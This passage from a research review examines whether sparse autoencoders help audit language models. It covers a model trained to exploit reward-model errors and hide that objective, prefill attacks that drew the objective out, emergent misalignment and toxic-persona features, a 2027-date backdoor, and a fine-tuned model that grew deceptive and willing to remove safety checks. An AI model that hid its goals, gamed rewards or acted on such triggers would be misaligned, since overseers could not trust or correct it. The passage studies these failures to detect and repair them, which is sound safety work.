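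The model also had to keep its objective secret, or the audit would have been too easy. One of the 47 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by such errors. The researchers also included prompts designed to extract a confession, and the simulated reward model penalised the model for confessing.

The five held-out errors are therefore absent from the examples and rewards that shaped the model's behaviour, but the documents describe all five. An SAE corpus contains the fictional study and the written explanation of the fault only if it includes these documents.

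### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its objective. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample had 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, of which about 450 (0.01%) were the synthetic documents. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

The teams first looked for any worrying behaviour, then had to explain why the model tended to end poems with lines about the poem itself. This habit was one of the five held-out errors. To win, a team had to trace it to what the model had learned about reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. The hard part was discovering that the model had learned about them. An auditor who had discovered this could get the model to list all 52 errors by asking about the Oxford study by name.

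| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | SAE features and prefilled answers, then a feature for reward-model errors | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then keyword searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
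| 4 | Conversation only | No discovery | 14 or more | 70 or more |

Team 1 had only one researcher at the time of the discovery. Because the instructions had mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours, the researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features active on the full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the synthetic documents.

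Team 2 needed more steps. They talked to the model, noticed odd habits, and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to act on one of them, such as by recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. By looking at features with similar directions, they found a few training transcripts in which the red team, who had built the model, had accidentally left the model's private planning. The transcripts gave them the idea for a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack exposed more habits, and the team wrote a prompt listing everything they had seen. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was one for reward-model errors.

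Team 3 used no SAEs. They made the model begin its answers as if it were planning in private, drew hundreds of continuations, and noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. They had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for Carlos Mendoza, an invented person whose name happened to appear in both the reinforcement learning data and the documents. A keyword search based on the repeated mentions would also have brought up the documents at once.

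The table is weak evidence that SAEs cut the time from six hours to an hour and a half, because Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. The researcher in New York solved the game before most of the California-based members had woken up, and the organisers split the team so that the others could keep playing. Team 1 is therefore a separate team only because it finished early. The rest of the original team had the same tools and took longer than the team without SAEs. The game shows that SAEs can lead an auditor to the fault, but it had too few players, with too varied experience, to give much idea of how much time they save.

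The teams trained all the SAEs in the game on a corpus that included the documents. It was a mixture of the three samples of training data, with 96.6% pretraining text and 3.4% chat data. After the game, Marks and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the pretraining text alone had better features for reward-model errors, which surprised them because the mixture had contained so little chat data. They suggest that even a little chat data may cause separate aspects of the model's representation of the assistant to merge into general "assistant" features. If so, the makeup of a corpus can make the features for a concept less distinct even when the corpus contains that concept.

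### Is an SAE just a search engine for its corpus?

After the game, Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which needs far fewer resources, would have worked. It uses a small separate model to turn each document into a vector, then ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. When the researchers searched the pretraining sample with Team 1's sentence about concerning behaviours, a synthetic document ranked 20th. Only one document in 10,000 was synthetic, so a person reading at random would have needed to read thousands to find one.

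This result weakens the case for SAEs. Marks and colleagues first took Team 1's success as a sign that the SAE could expose knowledge the model was hiding. But the search model had no access to the audited model, so it could not have exposed anything hidden there. The SAE feature may also have responded only to the sentence's subject, the odd behaviour of AI systems, and led the researcher to documents on the same subject. Fabien Roger, one of the paper's co-authors, later wrote in a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) that searching the dataset in this way "obviously helps a ton" with this model.

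To test the charge, Marks and colleagues tried more queries. Semantic search worked for queries about AI systems and sometimes for descriptions of a particular error, such as "recommending popular movies". It usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model adds chocolate to a recipe. Such an example doesn't mention AI, so it has little in common with a document about reward models.

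The SAE did much better on these examples. In one, a user asks what wedding rings are made of, and the model answers with gold and adds its atomic number. A feature for reward-model errors ranked 18th out of a million by total activity on that short conversation. It ranked 51st on a poem that ended by describing itself. The researchers also measured which features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 everyday questions. Eighty-three were active there more than 90% of the time. Two of those were for reward-model errors, so the model was apparently representing these errors before it began its answer.

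SAEs can therefore connect texts on different subjects, such as a recipe and documents about reward models, because the model's activations on them have something in common. Marks and colleagues compare the method to training data attribution, which looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. The SAE links the behaviour to a feature, and the examples that activate the feature most strongly then lead to the documents. The test was not blind, however, because the researchers already knew which features they wanted and thought of inspecting the marker only after noticing that one of those features was often active there.

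Using an SAE in this way is still searching a corpus, with an activation as the query instead of a sentence. The auditor can't find documents about reward-model errors if the corpus contains none. The feature might also be missing altogether.

### Leaving out the documents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same game to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the win rate to 42%. Both figures are for agents with a full set of tools,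 so they don't show how much SAEs contributed, though the researchers found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. In one run that Anthropic published, the agent reported counting more than 630 references to the fictional study.

Bricken and colleagues also varied the SAE's training corpus. According to the summary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the audited model's own training data, but failed with one whose corpus left out the synthetic documents. The second SAE had not learned clear features for reward-model errors.

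In the Sonnet measurements, concepts that were rare in the SAE corpus were also rare in the model's own training data. This comparison largely removes that confound. The audited model had been trained extensively on documents about the errors and constantly acted on them, and features for the errors were active at the start of nearly every answer. Although this knowledge was well established in the model, an SAE trained without the documents still didn't represent it clearly.

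The frequency threshold from Sonnet suggests roughly why such a small change to the corpus mattered so much. By that rule, an SAE with a million live features has an even chance of learning a concept that appears about once in a million tokens. If the synthetic documents are of ordinary length, they supply about one token in 10,000, and many of those tokens concern reward-model errors, which puts the topic well above the threshold. Without the documents, reward models come up only in general text, where mentions may well be too rare to reach the threshold.

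The agents may have failed because the SAE had no feature for reward-model errors. Alternatively, the SAE may have had a feature that responded to the fault, but with a label that was based on ordinary texts and did not show the connection. In most SAE work, researchers use the same corpus to train the features and to interpret them, so removing the documents affects both steps. The absence of clear features favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

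The result raises two concerns for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The first is that SAEs may amount to a complicated form of semantic search over incriminating data. The second is that they may capture only concepts that their corpus states often and directly, and miss those that a model infers from hints across many documents. The second concern has not been tested on the Haiku model, whose documents state every error explicitly. Marks and colleagues warn that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for anyone with access to the data.

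### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a natural language autoencoder on the same model. This kind of autoencoder compresses an activation into a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features.

It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If **h** is the activation and *z* is the description that the verbaliser writes for it, training tries to minimise

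$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output and 𝔼 is the average over activations and descriptions. Apart from the missing sparsity penalty, this is the same kind of loss as an SAE's. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that allow a better reconstruction earn a higher reward.

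This loss does not require the descriptions to make sense to a person, and in early experiments some of them degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, and later penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting style. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training and 60–80% after the full process.

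The verbaliser has an advantage over an SAE because it is not limited to a fixed dictionary and can combine ordinary words into a phrase like "known reward model biases". But its descriptions fairly often contain false claims about the text, although the general theme is usually right. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They have also used the method on Anthropic's commercial models.

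For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and an SAE on generic text without any of the synthetic documents. Both used the same layer, just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. To win, its report had to show that the model knew about reward-model errors as a documented phenomenon, not merely list the model's odd habits.

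The researchers repeated the audit with different tools and different access to the training data:

| Training data open to search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit over search alone | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining and all later data | Higher win rate | No reliable improvement |

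In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the verbaliser's descriptions across the answer, and found several identifying the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. These descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where Marks and colleagues had found their features. Some included the name of the Oxford study.

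The SAE's evidence was less useful. The SAE had features for individual errors, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general concept of a reward-model bias. An auditor who has already read the recipe learns little from the chocolate feature. The auditor needs to know what connects the chocolate, the film recommendations and the missing advice to see a doctor, and the SAE's features did not show this.

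This result counts against the hope that an SAE can represent a new behaviour through familiar concepts. General text contains recipes, films and doctors, so the SAE could represent those parts of the behaviour. Such text presumably also contains some discussion of reward models. Yet the agent could not work out the explanation from the features it saw. Under the lenient reading of Casper's item, the SAE failed a fair test.

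The middle row of the table supports the semantic-search objection in a different way. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search the full data. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with the full data assumed that the fault came from the later training and spent most of their time looking there. For this model, simple search worked very well once the auditor looked in the right place, and inspecting the activations was almost a distraction.

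### Where the new method gets its knowledge

Both halves of the natural language autoencoder started as copies of the audited model, which had learned from the synthetic documents. The documents were absent from the autoencoder's training text but had already shaped its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as training that draws out knowledge the model already had. The autoencoder's success therefore does not prove that a method can find a fault without ever having seen the relevant data.

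Both methods were trained on the same generic data in this experiment, but only the SAE started without any knowledge of language. Its features acquire their meaning from the training corpus, so removing the documents from that corpus removes the SAE's only source of information about how the model represents the Oxford study.

The inherited knowledge also makes the descriptions harder to interpret. When the verbaliser mentions the Oxford study, the activation may represent that study, or it may represent something vaguer, such as an awareness of being rated, and the verbaliser may supply the rest from memory. The researchers say that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than an activation contains. A useful check would be to start the autoencoder from an ordinary copy of Haiku that had never seen the documents, then apply it to the audited model's activations. If it still described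 reward-model errors, the information would have to come from the activations.

This may not matter much to a developer, who can always copy the audited model and so can use a method that relies on its knowledge. The agent also found the right answer. However, the result depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual errors but not the idea of reward-model bias, much like the SAE at the earlier layer. Compute is also a limitation, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. The method mainly helped agents explain odd habits they had already seen in the model, and did not help them find significantly more.

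The grading may have helped a little, because the researchers added a clause to reward evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rubric undervalued. The clause seems reasonable for an audit without training data, and evidence from SAE features could have earned the same credit.

### An off-the-shelf SAE on a copy of the model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model. Marks estimates that building it took the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, though he thinks another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a second version from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and released it for other researchers. Their result is more encouraging for SAEs.

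They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the later training with a simpler method that teaches the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The model learned to exploit the five held-out errors and to keep its objective secret. It resisted questioning better than the Haiku version. Marks and colleagues got the Haiku model to reveal information about reward-model errors in 11.4% of attempts by having it complete a passage about an assistant with strange behaviours, but this almost never worked on the Llama model after its secrecy training. However, the Llama model responded only slightly more to new preferences attributed to reward models than to those attributed to other groups, while for Haiku that gap widened by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model may therefore have learned a less general version of the objective.

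Sheshadri and colleagues examined the altered model with an existing SAE from the company Goodfire. The SAE was trained on the original Llama model's activations on a large public collection of chatbot conversations, so its training involved neither the documents nor the altered model. The researchers used the prompts from their own training data, added up each feature's activity on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

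One of the SAE features was active when the model exploited many different errors, including when it gave a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had connected these exploits with what it had read about reward models, and that SAEs might be useful in audits even if they haven't been trained on the audited model and its data.

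Their summary describes this feature as related to reinforcement learning. In ordinary conversations, however, it was active mainly on technical and scientific content, such as chemical terms, and also on text about machine learning and AI. An auditor who labelled it from those conversations would probably have called it a feature for technical language. That label fits some of the exploits, since populations and decimal places look technical. But a careful auditor might have noticed that the feature was also active on film recommendations and encouragement to vote, which the label doesn't fit.

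Noticing this is much easier for someone who already knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the full list of errors, so they could recognise a feature that tracked them. They did not run a blind game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. An auditor with access to the synthetic documents could have run the feature over them and found the Oxford study among its strongest examples, but would then have been using the documents to label the feature.

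The Llama result makes the second explanation for the failed audits more plausible. An SAE trained without the documents can have a feature that responds to the fault, even if its label on ordinary text doesn't explain why. This is consistent with the Haiku results, because an active feature is much weaker evidence than a correct explanation from an auditor who started with no knowledge of the fault. The two SAEs were also trained on different corpora and applied to different models, so it is hard to say why one had a feature that tracked many of the errors while the other appeared to have only features for individual errors.

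The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* also reports that, in the openly released model, a consistent set of features behaves differently when the model hides its objective than when it confesses. Some of the difference came from the new training, and some from existing language habits that the training had strengthened. Finding those features requires examples of both concealment and confession, which an auditor who doesn't know the objective would not have. The post does not propose the comparison as an auditing method.

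### No attempt at a repair

These studies all test whether an auditor can find the fault, and none tries to remove it with an SAE. Marks and colleagues came closest when they used steering to look for features that influenced the exploits. For each feature, they measured how much steering changed the model's tendency to produce a telltale answer, such as one with chocolate in a lasagne. Features for reward-model errors ranked highly for both trained and held-out errors, provided the researchers steered strongly and ignored the sign of the effect.

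Marks and colleagues had to ignore the direction of the effect because it was often the opposite of what they expected. For some errors, strengthening the feature made the exploit much less likely, so someone who weakened that feature to fix the model might have made it worse. A gap in the SAE's dictionary was not the problem, since its corpus included the synthetic documents and it had some of the clearest relevant features found so far. They also briefly tried steering with honesty-related features and stage-wise model diffing to help with the audit. Neither was effective, although they did not study these methods enough to be confident.

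If someone tried to repair the model by suppressing the generic SAE's feature for chocolate in recipes, the model might stop adding chocolate but would keep its other habits. It would also still respond when told about an error it had not been trained to exploit.

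## Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour that the fine-tuning data never showed

Researchers at OpenAI used SAE features to correct emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Nobody tried to repair the model with the hidden objective, which had a different fault.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona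 Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues found the effect in many more settings. They wrote questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than cartoonishly wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was just as susceptible. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect training draws on something the model already represents. In its private reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as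 having a "bad boy" persona.

Other models are less susceptible. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six small models on narrow bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the original code datasets, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original pattern.

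### How the features were ranked

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, which has had no chat training. They used middle-layer activations from 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, with 64 features active per token. They then applied the SAE unchanged to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

The researchers used one ranking of features for all the experiments. They averaged each feature's rise on the 44 evaluation prompts across nine misaligned models, then numbered the features by rank.

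They first steered with each of the top 1,000 features, using a push of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of the 40, they looked for the strongest push that stayed within their limit on incoherent answers. The most effective feature was number 10, the toxic persona, which had more control over the behaviour than the nine features that had risen more.

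### What the toxic persona feature represents

In ordinary web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. One of the strongest examples is a conversation in which two German airmen joke about shooting at mansions. In chat logs, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. The feature's peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is good evidence that the feature represents a type of character rather than harmful requests in general.

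Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made its answers resemble those of a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on controlling people from childhood. Steering fine-tuned models away from the feature suppressed their misalignment.

Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction. One is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, such as a mock yoga lesson that ends with the reader crashing to the mat. The features also have different effects. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a satire feature causes factual errors.

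Wang and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning on bad car advice would strengthen the toxic persona. They steered the original model towards that persona, without fine-tuning it, and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like a character who would give such advice, and that character also misbehaves in other ways.

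This may explain why an SAE trained on general text did better here than in the audit of the Haiku model. The concept that connected the recipes, films and missing medical advice in that audit was a bias of reward models, which general text seldom discusses. The connecting concept here is a nasty or sarcastic character, which is common on the web. If the frequency threshold from Sonnet roughly holds for GPT-4o, a dictionary of 2.1 million features should easily include a feature for such a character.

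### Repair by steering and repair by training

OpenAI has reported two repairs for emergent misalignment, and only one of them uses the SAE.

The best steering result came from a feature that fine-tuning had weakened. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour looked at the 1,000 features that fine-tuning had weakened most. The feature with the largest fall is active on explanatory text, especially at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When he steered the misaligned models towards it, both misaligned and incoherent answers fell below 1% in every model. The other features that restored good behaviour all increased incoherence.

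Dupré la Tour found that many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when he steered the original model away from them. He concludes that they protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it. A developer could repair a model by strengthening the assistant features without identifying the bad character or knowing what had gone wrong, provided they could check that the behaviour had improved.

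The other repair is further fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. They give the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%. This repair was also incomplete. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their normal level after 180 steps, and after training on health advice the toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original model.

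How quickly training restores good behaviour may depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were evened out, the models could be switched repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

To meet Casper's later forecast, an SAE repair would have to compete with fine-tuning. Steering towards the assistant feature comes close to fine-tuning on the misalignment score, which both methods bring below 1%. But fine-tuning needs only a few hundred correct answers and changes the model permanently, whereas steering requires a very large SAE and has to be applied whenever the model runs. The steering tests measured only misalignment and incoherence, so they do not show whether the model lost other abilities.

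### An early warning

The SAE may be more useful for detecting misalignment early. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and the most relevant features were enough to classify a model accurately from a single evaluation prompt. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the researchers had chosen the features using some of the same models.

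Datasets that mixed good and bad answers gave a stronger result. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring the feature would therefore have warned a developer of a problem that the behavioural test missed.

The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature's increased activation was therefore some sign of a fault it was not selected to detect. When the researchers repeated the model diffing on prompts that revealed the new behaviour, they found two features that matched the behaviour better,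 one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers written by people, whether good or bad, sometimes made it slightly incoherent and gave it a moderate to high misalignment score, but activation of the toxic persona feature stayed fairly low. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, in which some of the incoherent answers happen to be malicious. Even so, a developer who monitored only this feature could have missed the problem.

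### Which data lacked the misbehaviour

The malicious answers were missing from both the fine-tuning data and the SAE corpus. But that corpus has 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, so it must contain many villains, insults and examples of sarcastic bad advice. The result therefore satisfies Casper's item only on a lenient reading.

Vetter and colleagues collected web documents about villains. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did. The questions and answers produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The content matters, but it seems to have a large effect only when it appears as something an assistant says. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the language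 model's writing style was responsible.

The selection examples are a bigger problem for a claim of discovery, because the evaluation prompts were known to elicit the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this unfair advantage, and they repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets instead, data a developer would always have. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone who read through the top 100 would have found all four.

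This is the closest the study comes to finding a fault without examples of it. An auditor who saw that fine-tuning on bad car advice had strengthened a feature for toxic characters would have good reason to test the model for malice. But the researchers already knew which features they sought, and they leave open whether anyone could identify the relevant features without a test for the misbehaviour. Two of their ten features were outside the top 1,000 on this ranking. They also describe the case as fairly easy, because the misbehaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

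Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment without an SAE, by asking the model questions. The SAE later helped explain it.

### Replications on open models

Arditi and Chen's *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The features covered fictional villains, psychological manipulation, sarcasm and cruelty. Ablating ten of them at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers and kept the model coherent, though some misalignment remained. Many of the same features also rose in a model trained on good medical advice, though by less.

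Unlike OpenAI's, Arditi and Chen's SAE corpus included insecure code and bad medical advice from earlier studies of emergent misalignment. These made up around 0.5% of the corpus, and the rest was about 70% pretraining text and 30% chat. The corpus therefore contained the narrow fault but not the broad misbehaviour that follows from it. Arditi and Chen also trained SAEs on other mixtures, and those trained on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer misalignment-relevant features than those trained on chat.

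This is evidence that the corpus matters even when the concept is common. OpenAI succeeded with pretraining text alone, but its SAE had 16 times as many features and roughly 200 times as much training data, which may have made up for the lack of chat data. The finding contrasts with the Haiku audit, where adding a little chat to the corpus made the features for reward-model errors worse.

Vetter and colleagues used these same SAEs for Llama and Qwen, so their results on both models have the same limitation. Their Gemma results are better evidence because they used SAEs that Google had released for general use. In Gemma 3 27B, steering towards a single feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Of the 126 features they selected by label across the four models, 25 could induce misalignment. Features drawn at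 random from among those that had risen most almost never did, so the labels were informative.

Steering away from a feature for megalomaniac declarations also reduced Gemma 2 9B's rate of misaligned answers to close to 1%, whether it had been fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security data. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed was just as effective. For example, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the rate in the medical version of Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%. Across the models, misalignment was harder to reduce in versions trained on bad security advice, and neither approach made the answers more coherent.

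### Directions found without an SAE

A simpler method can also control emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made a normal model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models better behaved. The method requires examples of the misbehaviour, and it may also pick up irrelevant differences between the answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which built such a direction from 50 pairs of answers, notes that it might partly encode content or style.

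Nadaf avoided both problems. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker. He repeated this in four unrelated fields and found that the resulting directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random direction of the same size had no such effect. (Removing them during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment from developing.)

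Nadaf needed no misaligned model or misaligned answers, so SAEs are not the only way to find the relevant directions in advance. But he had to guess that recklessness was the right thing to look for. An SAE provides a ranked list of candidates to someone without such a guess, which is the advantage Peng and colleagues' rule predicts. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler approaches, though this is an impression and not a measured comparison.

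Work that did not use SAEs also supports the idea that the persona exists before the harmful fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used only a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Activations from the pretrained-only version worked as well. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction between two models that shared only their pretraining, and 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses this direction depends on the fine-tuning method, so a monitor built around one persona feature may work for some methods but not others.

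### A bias that appears in 2027

Emergent misalignment usually appears across many kinds of prompts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues studied a version that is harder to notice, in which the model generalises from narrow data but misbehaves only when a trigger is present. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data paired dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. When the date was in 2027, the fine-tuned model also favoured Israel on unrelated subjects, for example by choosing Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency.

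In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) reproduced this experiment with Qwen3-8B and an existing SAE. They had already found five features that helped control several ordinary backdoors, which a developer or attacker plants by training on the trigger and the bad behaviour together. Those five were not strongly active on the new backdoor and did not reliably stop it. The researchers then examined the features most specific to this model and found two that consistently controlled the bias, both specialised for Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

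The fine-tuning data contained no opinions about intelligence agencies, but it did mention Israel, which is also a fairly common subject in general text. The SAE again had a feature for the concept behind the new behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues already knew that the date was the trigger, but neither feature concerns the date, so an auditor who relied on these features would learn what the bias was about but not when it appears.

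The year 2027 was also in the fine-tuning data, where an auditor might have noticed the odd pattern of dishes. An inductive backdoor is harder to find when the model also has to infer the trigger, because the auditor has no example of the trigger in the data and so no obvious prompt on which to compare the two models' features.

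## Removing a concept during training to prevent a failure no example shows

A developer who has no prompt that triggers a fault cannot test for it, but may be able to prevent it by removing a concept that the fault depends on and the model doesn't need for its task. Researchers have tried this mainly with SHIFT, which removes concepts from a classifier that has already learned to use them, and Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which blocks them as the model trains.

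### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on the task that Muhamed and colleagues later reused, in which the training biographies cover only male professors and female nurses. They built their classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model.

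A classifier can get every training example right by learning either gender or profession. Most remedies need labelled examples that separate the two, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT does not need them, and Casper praised the paper for this. He called the task a toy one, but thought it resembled real debugging, in which testers may not know in advance what they are looking for.

The first step is to find the SAE features that the classifier depends on. Let *C*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y* for biography *x*. The effect of feature *i* is how much worse the classifier does without it:

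$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

Ablating every feature in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from the slope of *m* at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. By this estimate, 67 features had a large effect.

A person then read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, taken from a large public collection called The Pile, and looked at which words the feature made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers ablated all 55 and then, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

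| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct for worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ideal, trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These scores come from a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A score of 50% in the gender column means the classifier ignores gender. SHIFT with retraining matches the ideal classifier's overall accuracy, but its accuracy for the worst-served group is about three points lower.

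The person's judgement of which features to ablate worked as well as having the labels. When Marks and colleagues used balanced labels to choose 55 features instead, overall accuracy was again 88.5%, and accuracy for the worst-served group was lower than with the person's choices, at 62.9%. They couldn't apply SHIFT to the model's individual neurons because almost none had a recognisable meaning. Even when they used balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

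Male nurses and female professors were absent from both the classifier's training data and the examples used to find the 67 features. Gender was hardly missing, since ordinary text calls people "he" or "she" all the time. The Pile presumably contains some male nurses, which may have made it easier to see that a feature stood for gender and not for nursing. At best, this is a success on the lenient reading of Casper's item.

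### Deleting the words works as well

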